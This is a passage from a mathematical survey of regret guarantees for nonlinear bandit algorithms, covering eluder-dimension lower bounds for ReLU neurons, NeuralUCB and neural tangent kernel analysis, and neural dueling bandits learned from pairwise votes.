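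| Class | Features needed to write it as an increasing link applied to a linear score | Eluder dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Linear scores | $d$ | Order $d\log(R/\varepsilon)$ |
| Parities of $d$ entries | At least $2^{d/2}-1$ | At most $d$ |
| ReLU neuron with a bias | At most $d+1$ | At least $(R/4\varepsilon)^{d/2}$ |

The bound in the last row holds when $\varepsilon$ is below $R/4$ and $\theta$ and $b$ together have length at most $R$. Its proof takes only a few lines. Let the true score be zero everywhere. Choose a set of unit vectors such that no two of them have an inner product above $1-\varepsilon$, and for each vector $u$ in the set define the neuron

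$$f_u(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(u^\top x-(1-\varepsilon)\big).$$

This neuron gives $u$ a score of $\varepsilon$ and every other vector in the set a score of zero. It therefore agrees with the truth on all the others, in whatever order the learner tries them, so the whole set is an eluder sequence at any tolerance just below $\varepsilon$. A standard packing argument shows that a sphere in $d$ dimensions has room for at least $(1/2\varepsilon)^{d/2}$ such vectors. With $d=50$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is $5^{25}$, or about $3\times10^{17}$. For a linear class of the same size, $d\log(R/\varepsilon)$ is about 150.

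### A cap that no algorithm can find

This bound shows only that the eluder analysis gives no useful guarantee. But for a neuron with a high threshold, a direct argument shows that every algorithm fails.

Suppose the options are all the points on the unit sphere in 50 dimensions, and the score is

$$f(x)=10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta^\top x-0.9),$$

where $\theta$ is an unknown unit vector. The best option is $\theta$ itself, with a score of 1. The score is positive only on the cap of points whose inner product with $\theta$ exceeds 0.9. In three dimensions such a cap covers 5% of the sphere, but in 50 dimensions it covers about $1.3\times10^{-19}$ of it. Two options outside the cap both score zero, so a vote between them is a fair coin flip wherever the cap is. A learner that shows random pairs would need about $3.7\times10^{18}$ rounds, on average, to put one option in the cap. At a million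 comparisons a second, that would take over 100,000 years.

Choosing pairs more cleverly doesn't help. Until the learner shows an option inside the cap, every vote it receives is a coin flip, so its choices can't depend on where the cap is. If $\theta$ is uniformly random, each option the learner shows lies in the cap with probability $1.3\times10^{-19}$. Over $T$ rounds it shows $2T$ options, so the probability that any of them lies in the cap is at most $2.7\times10^{-19}\,T$. Each round before the learner finds the cap adds an average regret of 1. After $10^{18}$ rounds, the expected regret is therefore at least 73% of $T$, for any algorithm and any amount of computation.

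Even if the learner tried an option inside the cap, it would probably not notice the difference. In 50 dimensions nearly all of the cap lies close to its edge, so the first option inside it would typically score about 0.04 and beat a zero-scoring option about 51% of the time. The learner would have to repeat that comparison thousands of times to distinguish the result from a coin flip.

Foster and Rakhlin give a simpler example of the same difficulty. There are $A$ options, all worth 1/2 except one that is worth 1, and the class has one function for each option that could be the best one. The class has only $A$ functions, so the logarithm of its size is $\log A$, but any learner has regret of order $\min(A, T)$. They conclude that generalising across decisions is, in some sense, harder than generalising across contexts.

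The cap example therefore depends on the learner choosing from the whole sphere. With a short list of answers per round, a high threshold no longer makes exploration hopeless. If each question came with ten random answers, almost certainly none of them would be in the cap, so the best available answer would score zero and showing any of the ten would add no regret. If one of the ten were always in the cap, the learner could find it by trying all ten.

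### Settling for a local maximum

In *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Yang and Ma (2021) prove that finding the global maximum of a one-layer network can take a number of samples exponential in the input dimension, even when the learner observes scores without noise. They therefore aim for a local maximum. An option counts as an approximate local maximum if the score's gradient there has length at most $\varepsilon_g$ and its second derivative is at most $\varepsilon_h$ in every direction. Their *local regret* compares the learner's total score with the total from choosing the worst such option every round.

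Their algorithm, ViOlin, keeps a distribution over possible networks and in each round plays the option with the highest average predicted score. It then measures the true score there, and takes tiny steps in random directions from the previous option to measure the slope and curvature of the true score at that point. The learner updates its distribution to predict all of these measurements. If the true score was still rising at the previous option, an accurate model predicts the rise too, so the next choice must improve. Leaving out prediction errors, the score increases by at least

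$$\frac{\|\nabla f\|^2}{2\zeta},$$

where $\zeta$ is a bound on the curvature. Scores are at most 1, so such improvements can't go on indefinitely.

Optimistic algorithms need a limit on how wrong any network consistent with the data could be about an untried option. ViOlin only has to predict well at the options it visits, so the relevant measure of complexity is much smaller. The sequential Rademacher complexity measures how well functions in a class can match random signs when the inputs may depend on earlier signs. For two-layer networks, it grows polynomially with the dimension and the size of the weights, while the eluder dimension grows exponentially.

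The local regret bound for two-layer networks with smooth activations and bounded weights is of order $T^{3/4}/\varepsilon^2$, with $\varepsilon_g=\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon_h$ of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound drops below $T$ after $\varepsilon^{-8}$ rounds, or 100 million for $\varepsilon=0.1$. The guarantee becomes global if every local maximum is a global one. This holds, for example, when the activation is increasing and convex and all the output weights are negative, because the score is then a concave function of the option. In that case, Dong and colleagues obtain ordinary regret of order $T^{7/8}$.

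Local regret can be a very weak standard, though. If we smooth the corner of the ReLU in the cap example, every option well outside the cap is a local maximum with a score of zero, so a learner that never finds the cap has no local regret.

ViOlin is also hard to adapt to votes, because it measures slopes by dividing a tiny difference in score by a tiny step. A difference of 0.01 gives the better option a 50.25% chance of winning, and the learner needs about 40,000 votes to bring the standard error down to 0.25 percentage points, the size of that advantage. Dong and colleagues assume noiseless scores for a related reason. They prove, in a special case with noise, that any algorithm needs at least $\sqrt d$ steps to find even a local maximum, so with noise a regret bound that doesn't depend on the dimension of the options is impossible in general.

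### One-layer networks without a bias

Another way out is to restrict the network. Xu, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits with ReLU Neural Networks*, prove regret of order $\sqrt T$ for a sum of $k$ neurons,

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^k\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i^\top x),$$

with noisy numerical rewards. As in the cap example, the learner can choose any point on the unit sphere.

A ReLU neuron is linear on each side of the boundary where it switches on. Once the learner knows which neurons are on for a given option, the score is a linear function of the unknown weights. The algorithm, OFU-ReLU, uses this fact in two phases:

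1. For a fixed number of rounds it plays random options. It then fits the network by least squares, which gives an estimate $\tilde\theta_i$ of each neuron's weights.
2. It fixes the on/off pattern according to these estimates, so that neuron $i$ counts as on whenever $\tilde\theta_i^\top x\ge0$. It then runs an ordinary optimistic algorithm for linear scores, which keeps learning the weights but not the pattern.

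The estimates only need to give the correct pattern at the best option $x^*$. How accurate they must be depends on the gap $\nu$, the smallest value of $|\theta_i^\top x^*|$ over the neurons. If every estimate is within $\nu/2$ of the truth, the pattern is correct at $x^*$ and at all other options that are not too close to an estimated boundary. The second phase considers only these options.

The analysis of the first phase can't rule out an estimate close to $-\theta_i$ instead of $\theta_i$, which would make the neuron appear off when it is on. The second phase therefore uses $2kd$ features instead of $kd$, so that the linear regression can correct a reversed neuron.

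The regret is, up to logarithms,

$$k^{14}d^3\max(\nu^{-8},d^4)+kd\sqrt T .$$

The first term is the regret from the random phase. For two neurons, five features and a gap of 0.1, it is about $2\times10^{14}$, ignoring constant factors. Even with a large gap, it is over a billion. Xu and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 rounds, in which their algorithm beat a linear method and three versions of NeuralUCB, an algorithm for wide networks. They set the random phase to 20 rounds by hand, so the simulations provide little evidence about the length the theorem requires.

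A second version, OFU-ReLU+, doesn't require $\nu$ as an input. It starts with a guess for $\nu$ and lowers it in stages. With the settings Xu and colleagues suggest, its stated regret is $k^{14}d^7+k^{14}d^3T^{1/4}+kd\sqrt T$. This expression omits the regret from stages in which the guess is still too high, because that regret doesn't grow with $T$. According to their proof sketch, the omitted regret can be proportional to the 32nd power of the ratio between the first guess and the true gap, which is a factor of $10^{32}$ if the first guess is ten times too large.

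The theorem assumes that every neuron in the true network has a weight vector of length 1, that no two neurons are nearly equal or nearly opposite, and that every output weight is 1. Xu and colleagues justify the first two assumptions on the grounds that small neurons are hard to estimate and similar ones are hard to tell apart. They consider the third less important because most of their proofs also work with output weights of 1 and −1, although the proof that the gap is positive does not. They also cite the lower bounds of Dong and colleagues as evidence that some restriction is necessary.

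The formula for the score has no bias term, and this assumption rules out the hidden cap. Without a bias, a neuron is active on half of the sphere, so a random option activates it half of the time. Exploration by votes is easy for a single neuron of this kind. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-u)=u$ for every $u$, the score difference between $x$ and $-x$ is exactly $\theta^\top x$. A learner that shows pairs of opposite options can therefore estimate $\theta$ by logistic regression, as it would for linear scores. With several neurons, such pairs identify only the sum of the weight vectors, so the learner also needs other comparisons.

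The result shows that $\sqrt T$ regret is possible for a nonlinear network without treating it as very wide, but it doesn't cover biases or deeper networks. It also assumes that the learner finds the exact least-squares fit, which can be computationally hard.

### When the algorithm is at fault

Some classes with an enormous eluder dimension are easy to learn with a different algorithm. Foster and Rakhlin state that the regret of an optimistic algorithm can be exponentially larger than the best achievable regret. A simple example has $5^{25}$ options, one worth 1 and the rest worth 0, and a learner that observes scores without noise. Another 59 options, each worth either 0 or 1/4, encode the position of the good option in binary. A learner that plays each of these 59 options once can identify the good one. An optimistic learner never plays them, because they are worth at most 1/4 while any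 untried option in the original set could be worth 1. It tries the original options one by one and needs about $1.5\times10^{17}$ rounds on average.

Dong and colleagues prove that an optimistic learner also explores too much with simple networks. In their example, the true score is linear, but the class contains slightly nonlinear alternatives, and the learner keeps testing them.

Foster and Rakhlin's alternative is an algorithm called Estimation-to-Decisions (E2D), which weighs the regret of a choice against the information it provides. The best achievable trade-off between the two, which they call the decision-estimation coefficient, measures the difficulty of a class. It gives an upper bound on E2D's regret and a lower bound on the regret of every algorithm, and the two bounds match up to the error in estimating the scores. The eluder dimension has no such general lower bound. In the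 cap example, however, E2D does no better than any other algorithm, because no option outside the cap provides any information about where the cap is.

### When the proof is at fault

In other cases the optimistic algorithm works well, but the eluder dimension overestimates its regret. Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2023) give an example in *A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation*, using a class of functions on a circle. Each function is linear on one half of the circle, where it reaches its maximum of 1. On the other half it is zero except at $N$ points, where it takes the value $\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ in any combination. The eluder dimension is at least $N$ because the values at some of these points don't determine the values at the others. But a learner doesn't need to know any of these values to find the maximum.

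Brukhim and colleagues define a *dissimilarity dimension* that is largely unaffected by such irrelevant detail. It measures how long a sequence of functions can be when the best option of each earlier function has nearly the same, clearly suboptimal value under all later ones. For the class on the circle, it is at most 16, and their regret bound for optimistic least squares doesn't depend on $N$. For ReLU neurons with a threshold, the new dimension is still exponential in the number of features. It has to be, because the exponential lower bound for this class applies to every algorithm.

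The sigmoid poses a related problem for the standard analysis, even when the score underneath is linear. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, study options with a loss between 0 and 1 whose mean is a sigmoid of $\theta^\top x$, with $\theta$ of length at most $S$. The best known regret bounds shrink in proportion to $\sqrt{c^*}$, where $c^*$ is the mean loss of the best option. With $S=10$, that option might fail only once in 22,000 tries. Bakhtiari and colleagues prove that the usual eluder dimension can grow exponentially with $S$ if there are enough features, which can cancel the gain from a small $c^*$.

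Their lower bound is mostly useful for showing growth rates. Its constants are so small that it exceeds the number of features only when $S$ is in the hundreds. The upper bounds that papers use are much worse at moderate $S$, as the factor of 30 million for $S=10$ shows.

Their remedy is a *localised* eluder dimension. They apply the definition to the expected excess loss of each function, meaning how much worse it predicts than the truth, and count only sequences with tolerances between $\varepsilon$ and a small upper limit $\sigma$. Large errors, which are possible where the sigmoid is flat, no longer enter the main count. The proof bounds the number of rounds with such errors separately. If $\sigma$ is at most a quarter of the link slope $\kappa$, the localised dimension is of order $d$ up to logarithms, with no factor of $1/\kappa$. Up to logarithms, the regret is then of order

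$$d\sqrt{S\,c^*\,T}$$

plus a term proportional to $e^S$ that grows only logarithmically with $T$.

Bakhtiari and colleagues work with numerical costs, and only part of the improvement would carry over to votes. A dueling bandit has no equivalent of a best option with a tiny $c^*$, because its ideal pair always splits the vote evenly. Ben Yahmed and colleagues do move $1/\kappa$ out of the main term for votes, in the case of linear scores.

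## NeuralUCB and the treatment of a wide network as linear

Xu and colleagues proved a regret bound of order $\sqrt T$ for a small network by restricting the network's form. Most other neural regret bounds instead assume a very wide network. Training moves each weight in such a network so little that the output is nearly a linear function of the weights, so the proof for linear scores works with few changes.

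Zhou, Li and Gu (2020) introduced NeuralUCB in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* and described it as the first neural bandit algorithm with a near-optimal regret guarantee. In each round, the learner sees $K$ options, plays one, and receives a numerical reward equal to that option's score $f(x)$ plus noise. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, regret over $T$ rounds can't exceed $T$.

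### How NeuralUCB chooses an option

The learner starts with random weights $\theta_0$, arranged so that the network's output is zero for every option. Each hidden layer consists of two identical halves, and the last layer gives them opposite signs. A round then goes as follows:

1. For every option, the learner computes the network's estimate $h(x;\theta)$ and its gradient $g(x;\theta)$, which lists how fast the output changes as each weight changes.
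2. It plays the option with the highest value of
$$h(x;\theta)+\gamma\sqrt{g(x;\theta)^\top Z^{-1}g(x;\theta)/m}.$$
3. It adds $gg^\top/m$ for the chosen option to the matrix $Z$, which starts as $\lambda I$.
4. It retrains the network from $\theta_0$ by gradient descent, minimising the squared error on all past rewards plus a penalty proportional to $m\lambda\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$.

The square root in step 2 is the relative width from the linear case, with the gradient in place of the features. $\gamma$ corresponds to $\beta$. If the network were a linear function of $x$ with one weight per feature, the gradient would be $x$ and NeuralUCB would be the standard optimistic algorithm.

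The matrix $Z$ has a row and a column for every weight. In one experiment on images of handwritten digits, Zhou and colleagues used a network with about 784,000 weights, so they kept only the diagonal of $Z$ instead of all of its roughly 600 billion entries.

### Why a wide network is nearly linear

Expanding the output around the initial weights gives

$$h(x;\theta)=h(x;\theta_0)+g(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0)+\text{remainder}.$$

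The first term is zero by construction. The second is linear in the change of the weights, and its fixed features are the gradient at initialisation. So the network behaves like a linear score as long as the remainder is small.

One hidden layer is enough to see why width helps. Up to a rescaling of the weights, the network is

$$h(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top x),$$

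where the $a_i$ and $w_i$ start out with sizes of order 1. Suppose training moves each of them by $c/\sqrt m$ in whichever direction raises the output. Each unit then adds about $c/m$, and together the $m$ units add about $c$. The remainder comes from products of two changes, which have size $c^2/m$. After the division by $\sqrt m$, the $m$ products add up to about $c^2/\sqrt m$. With $c=1$ and 10,000 units, the linear part is about 1 and the remainder about 0.01. Some units also switch on or off during training, but only a fraction of order $1/\sqrt m$ of them do, so their effect is similarly small.

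Many tiny weight changes add up to a large change in the output, while their interactions stay negligible. Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2022), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits*, give a general bound in which the remainder of the linear approximation is at most proportional to the squared distance between the weights and their starting values, and vanishes as the network widens. Zhou and colleagues prove that training keeps this distance to at most $2\sqrt{t/(m\lambda)}$ after $t$ rounds.

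The linear model also needs weights that reproduce the true scores. Over the whole run, $TK$ options come up, so this means solving $TK$ linear equations,

$$f(x^i)=g(x^i;\theta_0)^\top(\theta^*-\theta_0),$$

with one unknown per weight. If there are more weights than options and the gradients are linearly independent, a solution exists whatever $f$ is. Realizability then holds automatically on the options that come up. The vector $\theta^*$ is only a device for the proof, and nothing requires a network with these weights to have produced the scores. But for some score functions $\theta^*$ lies very far from $\theta_0$, and that distance enters the regret bound.

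### The neural tangent kernel and the effective dimension

The *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) measures how similar two options look to the network at initialisation. Its matrix $H$ has one row and one column for each of the $TK$ options, with entries

$$H_{ij}=\lim_{m\to\infty}\frac{g(x^i;\theta_0)^\top g(x^j;\theta_0)}{m}.$$

For one hidden layer and two options of length 1 at an angle $\varphi$, the formula that Salgia and colleagues give simplifies to

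$$k(\varphi)=2\cos\varphi\,\Big(1-\frac{\varphi}{\pi}\Big)+\frac{\sin\varphi}{\pi}.$$

The kernel gives a similarity of 2 for identical options, 0.94 for options 60 degrees apart, 0.32 at 90 degrees and 0 for opposite options, though papers scale it by slightly different constants. A reward for one option shifts the estimates for others in proportion to this similarity.

The *effective dimension* is

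$$\tilde d=\frac{\ln\det(I+H/\lambda)}{\ln(1+TK/\lambda)}.$$

The numerator, $D$, is the log-determinant that appears in the elliptical potential lemma before it is bounded in terms of the number of parameters. It equals the sum of $\ln(1+\mu_i/\lambda)$ over the eigenvalues $\mu_i$ of $H$. Eigenvalues far below $\lambda$ add almost nothing to this sum, so $\tilde d$ roughly counts the directions in which the gradients vary appreciably.

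### The theorem and its conditions

The regret bound of Zhou and colleagues holds under these conditions:

- Scores lie between 0 and 1, the noise is sub-Gaussian with scale $\nu$ (its tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation $\nu$), and the learner knows $T$ in advance.
- Every option has length 1, and the second half of its entries repeats the first. Any vector can be rescaled and doubled to satisfy this.
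- The smallest eigenvalue of $H$ is at least some $\lambda_0>0$.
- The learner knows a number $B\ge\sqrt{2\,\mathbf f^\top H^{-1}\mathbf f}$, where $\mathbf f$ lists the true scores of all $TK$ options.
- The penalty satisfies $\lambda\ge\max(1,1/B^2)$.
- The width $m$ exceeds a polynomial in $T$, $K$, the depth $L$, $1/\lambda$, $1/\lambda_0$, $1/B$ and $\log(1/\delta)$.
- Gradient descent takes steps of size proportional to $1/(mTL+m\lambda)$.

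Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_T\le3\sqrt{T(D+2)}\,\Big(\nu\sqrt{D+2+2\ln(1/\delta)}+2\sqrt\lambda\,B+e_J\Big)+1.$$

The term $e_J$ is the error from stopping gradient descent after $J$ steps. It falls exponentially in $J$, and $TL/\lambda$ steps, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough to bring it below $\sqrt\lambda B$. If $B$ is at most of order $\sqrt{\tilde d}$ and $\lambda$ is constant, the regret bound is $\tilde d\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors.

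The condition on $\lambda_0$ holds as long as no two options are parallel. As written, the condition excludes a fixed list of options, because the same option would appear in several rounds and $H$ would have identical rows. $H$ also includes options from future rounds, so the learner can't compute $\lambda_0$ or the smallest valid $B$ when it has to set the width and the penalty.

Gradient descent ends near the solution of a penalised linear regression on the gradients, and the rest of the proof follows the same steps as for linear scores. Each step adds an error from the linearisation, and the network must be wide enough to keep these errors negligible over all $T$ rounds. *Sample-Then-Optimize Batch Neural Thompson Sampling* (2022), for example, requires a width of order $T^{24}$.

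Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) prove a similar theorem for Thompson sampling in *Neural Thompson Sampling*. As in the Thompson sampling version of *Neural Dueling Bandits*, the learner draws one random number per option, here the option's reward, instead of a full set of weights. The conditions are nearly the same, except that the theorem fixes $\lambda$ at $1+1/T$, and the regret bound is again $\tilde d\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors. The theorem requires the width to be at least a high power of $T$, but Zhang and colleagues obtained good results with only 100 units per layer. They attribute this gap to the limits of current NTK theory. Hung and Hsieh (2022) use the same theory in *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits*, but replace the error bars with a bonus for weights that predict high rewards.

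### A bound that can exceed T

Zhou and colleagues describe their result as a regret bound of order $\tilde d\sqrt T$ for any bounded reward function. Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023) show in an appendix to *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* that $\tilde d$ can be so large that the bound is at least linear in $T$.

Part of their argument takes one line. All $TK$ eigenvalues of $H$ are at least $\lambda_0$, so

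$$\tilde d\ \ge\ \frac{TK\ln(1+\lambda_0/\lambda)}{\ln(1+TK/\lambda)}.$$

With 10,000 rounds, 5 options per round and $\lambda_0/\lambda=0.1$, the numerator is about 4,770 and, for $\lambda=1$, the denominator is 10.8. The effective dimension is then at least 440, and $\tilde d\sqrt T$ is at least 44,000, although regret cannot exceed 10,000. With the theorem's constants and logarithms included, the bound is over 1.4 million for noise of scale 1. If $\lambda_0/\lambda$ stays fixed, the gap widens with more rounds, because $\tilde d$ grows almost in proportion to $T$ and the bound grows almost like $T^{1.5}$.

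This applies only to the bound, and NeuralUCB's actual regret could be much smaller. One objection is that $\lambda$ and $\lambda_0$ need not stay fixed as $T$ grows.

Raising $\lambda$ does shrink $D$, but the bound also contains the term $6B\sqrt{T\lambda D}$, and $\lambda D$ increases with $\lambda$. For any $\lambda$ above $\lambda_0$, this term is at least about

$$5B\sqrt{K\lambda_0}\;T.$$

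$B$ can't be tiny either. The largest eigenvalue of $H$ is at most the sum of its diagonal, so $B$ is at least the root mean square of the scores, which is typically around 0.5. With 5 options and $\lambda_0=0.1$, the term is then at least $1.7T$ for every permitted $\lambda$. Deb and colleagues also conclude that no choice of $\lambda$ helps. The theorem for Thompson sampling fixes $\lambda$ between 1 and 2, so the question doesn't arise there.

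If the number of features is fixed, the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ must fall as $T$ grows, because the sphere becomes crowded and some options end up almost parallel. Two options at an angle $\varphi$ limit $\lambda_0$ to at most about $\varphi/\pi$, so a single pair 1 degree apart among all 50,000 options brings it down to 0.0056 or less. With $\lambda=1$, the lower bound on $\tilde d$ then drops from 440 to about 26, which no longer rules out an informative regret bound.

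However, a small $\lambda_0$ can raise $B$. If the two options that are 1 degree apart have scores that differ by 0.4, $B$ must be at least 5.4, but if their scores differ by 0.01, they hardly affect $B$. So $B$ measures how abruptly the true score changes between options that the network represents similarly.

In the extreme case, the score function has no pattern. Suppose an independent coin flip gives each option a score of 0 or 1, and no option comes up twice. Past rewards then provide no information about new options. With two options per round, the better one scores 3/4 on average and any learner averages 1/2, so every algorithm has expected regret $T/4$. Therefore no informative regret bound can hold for all bounded score functions, and this limit also applies to the alternative algorithms that Deb and colleagues propose. In NeuralUCB's bound, the difficulty appears in $B$, which for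 coin-flip scores is typically at least $\sqrt{TK}/2$, or about 112 in the example. A $B$ that grows like $\sqrt T$ makes the bound at least linear in $T$.

Deb and colleagues' worst case uses a score vector $\mathbf f$ of this rough kind, at an angle of 45 degrees to every eigenvector of $H$. No such vector exists when there are more than two eigenvectors, because the squared cosines must add up to 1. But they note that the argument only needs the dot product of $\mathbf f$ with every eigenvector to exceed some constant.

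The usual way to bound $B$ is to assume that $f$ belongs to the kernel's class of functions, called its *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*. Each function $f$ in this class has a norm $\|f\|$, which is larger for functions that vary more abruptly. Setting $B=\sqrt2\,\|f\|$ is then enough for any options and any number of rounds. This assumption is a form of realizability and is much stronger than boundedness.

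### Information gain and the repaired rate

Even with a bounded $B$, the regret bound is informative only if $\tilde d$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$. *Neural Contextual Bandits without Regret* (Kassraie and Krause, 2021) addresses this using the *maximum information gain* $\gamma_T$, the largest value the log-determinant can take for any $T$ options. (Some papers include a factor of 1/2.) Unlike $\tilde d$, $\gamma_T$ doesn't depend on which options appear.

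For the ReLU kernel with options on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, the best known upper bound on $\gamma_T$ is of order $T^{(d-1)/d}$, up to logarithms. The exponent comes from the eigenvalues of the kernel, whose eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics. There are about $j^{d-2}$ harmonics of frequency $j$, each with an eigenvalue of order $j^{-d}$. After $T$ rounds, a harmonic contributes significantly to $\gamma_T$ if $T$ times its eigenvalue is larger than a constant, which holds for frequencies up to about $T^{1/d}$. Counting the harmonics up to that frequency gives $T^{(d-1)/d}$. The eigenvalues fall so slowly because ReLU has a kink, which takes high frequencies to represent.

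With this estimate, a regret bound of $\gamma_T\sqrt T$ becomes

$$T^{3/2-1/d}.$$

Unless the options have some special structure, the first neural regret bounds grow linearly in $T$ for $d=2$ features and as $T^{1.4}$ for $d=10$, so they are uninformative for every problem with two or more features.

Kassraie and Krause repair this with a staged version of NeuralUCB. As with linear scores, the staging allows a smaller confidence width, here by a factor of $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$. The regret falls to $\sqrt{\gamma_T T}$, or

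$$T^{1-1/(2d)}.$$

This is sublinear for every $d$, but barely so when $d$ is large. For $d=10$, the average regret per round falls like $T^{-0.05}$, so halving it takes $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as many rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average regret is 0.5 after a million rounds and 0.25 after a trillion. For $d=2$, halving it takes only 16 times as many rounds.

Salgia and colleagues get better rates by replacing ReLU with smoother activations of the form $\max(0,u)^s$. Their regret is of order

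$$T^{\frac{2d+2s-3}{2d+4s-4}},$$

which equals the ReLU rate for $s=1$ and approaches $\sqrt T$ as $s$ grows. For $d=10$ and $s=2$, the exponent is 0.875, and halving the average regret takes 256 times as many rounds instead of a million. The improvement has a price, because the theorem requires $f$ to belong to the kernel's class, and smoother activations have a kernel whose class contains only smoother functions.

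Salgia and colleagues also report that staged algorithms do poorly in experiments because they explore too much. Their algorithm, NeuralGCB, uses both upper and lower confidence bounds to limit exploration, and in their experiments it beat NeuralUCB, neural Thompson sampling and the staged version.

These rates all assume the worst set of options. If the options' gradients lie near a low-dimensional subspace, $\tilde d$ can stay bounded and the original $\tilde d\sqrt T$ is a good bound. *Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) appeals to this possibility for a neural bandit that selects which generated answers to use in training a language model. The bound in its theorem depends on both $\tilde d$ and the norm term, so its $\sqrt T$ rate is useful only if both stay small.

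### The cost of fixed features

People use deep networks largely because training changes the features that the hidden layers compute. A linearised network has fixed features, which are the gradients of its output at the random starting weights, and training changes only the coefficient on each one.

Suppose a score depends on a single unknown direction $a$, as in $f(x)=\cos(3a^\top x)$. A network could align its hidden units with $a$ and then learn a function of one variable. The NTK depends only on the angle between two options, so it treats every direction alike, and the linearised network cannot favour $a$ even after the data reveal it. The worst-case exponent $1-1/(2d)$ therefore depends on the full number of features, even though the score varies along only one direction.

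The kernel's class also leaves out a single ReLU neuron when $d\ge3$, because the neuron's norm is infinite. Its squared norm is the sum over frequencies $j$ of its squared size at $j$ divided by the kernel's eigenvalue there. The squared size falls only like $j^{-4}$ while the eigenvalues fall like $j^{-d}$, so the sum diverges. A valid $B$ still exists for any finite set of options, but it grows without limit as the options fill the sphere, so the theory of wide ReLU networks gives no uniform bound on $B$ for a score that one ReLU neuron computes exactly.

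Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of fixed features with NeuralUCB$_0$, a variant that trains only the linear approximation around $\theta_0$. It has a comparable regret bound, but the full NeuralUCB did better in their experiments, which used three synthetic score functions with 20 features, including the cosine above, and four classification datasets. The theory can't explain this advantage because the proof treats the full network as a small perturbation of its linear approximation.

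The experiments also fell far outside the theorem's conditions. On the synthetic problems, a network with 20 hidden units and 420 weights was used for 40,000 options over 10,000 rounds. The linearised argument requires the weights to reproduce all 40,000 scores exactly, which so few weights can't do in general. Zhou and colleagues also chose the size of the exploration bonus by trying several values and keeping the best. The results are evidence that gradient-based exploration works for small networks that learn features, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Zhou and colleagues left an analysis beyond the NTK for future work.

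Recent bandit theory has mostly extended the kernel approach. *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2025) covers learners that explore with an ensemble of separately trained models, and its regret bound has an extra factor of $\sqrt{\tilde d}$. *Neural Contextual Bandits Under Delayed Feedback Constraints* (2025) studies delayed rewards using the same matrix, effective dimension and norm. The regret proof in *Neural Logistic Bandits* replaces the network by its gradient at $\theta_0$ before handling the sigmoid. The result of Xu and colleagues for one-layer networks is an exception to this approach.

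### Pretrained networks

Fixed features are easier to justify when the network starts from pretrained weights. The gradients at those weights reflect what the network learned in pretraining, so they may be good features even if they never change.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) investigated the linear treatment of language models in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They say that training shows *kernel behaviour* if the change in the output at each step is close to its linear approximation and the gradients stay close to their values before training. Fine-tuning then amounts to regression with a fixed kernel, computed from the gradients at the pretrained weights.

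In experiments on 14 language tasks with little training data, fine-tuning could often be described by treating the network as linear, provided the prompt was suitable. For a film review, the prompt might add "It was" and a blank, which the model would learn to fill with "great" or "terrible". This makes the new task resemble the one used in pretraining. The accompanying theory assumes that an infinitely wide pretrained model would already solve the prompted task perfectly, so fine-tuning has little left to change.

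Without a prompt, the standard method adds a new output layer to the pretrained network. Malladi and colleagues point out that their theoretical condition can't hold if this layer is randomly initialised, because the initial errors don't vanish as the network gets wider. In their experiments, the kernel performed well only with prompts. This matters for learning from preferences because RLHF reward models usually get a new output layer that produces a single score.

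Malladi and colleagues' results also concern short training runs on fixed datasets. Language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, and the kernel they derive for Adam describes only the early stage of training. An online learner that keeps retraining for thousands of rounds could move much further from its pretrained weights. Even if it stayed close, a regret bound would be useful only if the pretrained kernel had a small effective dimension on the options that come up and the true score had a small norm under that kernel.

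## Neural dueling bandits and learning a score from comparisons

NeuralUCB needs a numerical reward for every option it plays. Verma and colleagues carry its wide-network argument over to votes and prove a regret bound of order

$$\frac{\tilde d\,\sqrt T}{\kappa}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the link slope and $\tilde d$ is the effective dimension, now computed from pairs of options. The bound is informative only if $\tilde d$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$. Verma and colleagues assume that it does, but the known growth rate of the ReLU kernel's information gain is too fast for any problem with two or more features.

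### How the learner picks a pair

At the start of each round, the learner retrains its network on all past votes to minimise

$$\frac1m\mathcal L(\theta)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2,$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the logistic loss.

The first option on display, $x_{t,1}$, is the favourite, the one with the highest estimated score. For the confidence widths, the gradients at initialisation serve as fixed features, $\phi(x)=g(x;\theta_0)/\sqrt m$. A pair of options then has the feature difference $z=\phi(x)-\phi(x')$, and the matrix $V_t=\frac\lambda\kappa I+\sum_{s<t}z_sz_s^\top$ keeps the tally of past comparisons. The second option is the $x$ that maximises

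$$h(x;\theta_t)+\beta\,w_t(x,x_{t,1}),\qquad w_t(x,x')=\sqrt{z^\top V_t^{-1}z}.$$

Suppose the network scores A at 0.9, B at 0.7 and C at 0.2. The learner has often compared A with B, so the confidence width for that pair is 0.1, but the width for A and C is 0.9. Within these widths, B trails A by at least 0.1, but C could lead A by 0.2, so the learner shows A and C.

If no rival could outscore the favourite, the learner picks the favourite a second time, and Verma and colleagues leave these uninformative rounds out of the training data. The rule also requires the learner to compute only $K-1$ widths per round, instead of one for each of the $K(K-1)/2$ pairs.

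### From the confidence width to regret

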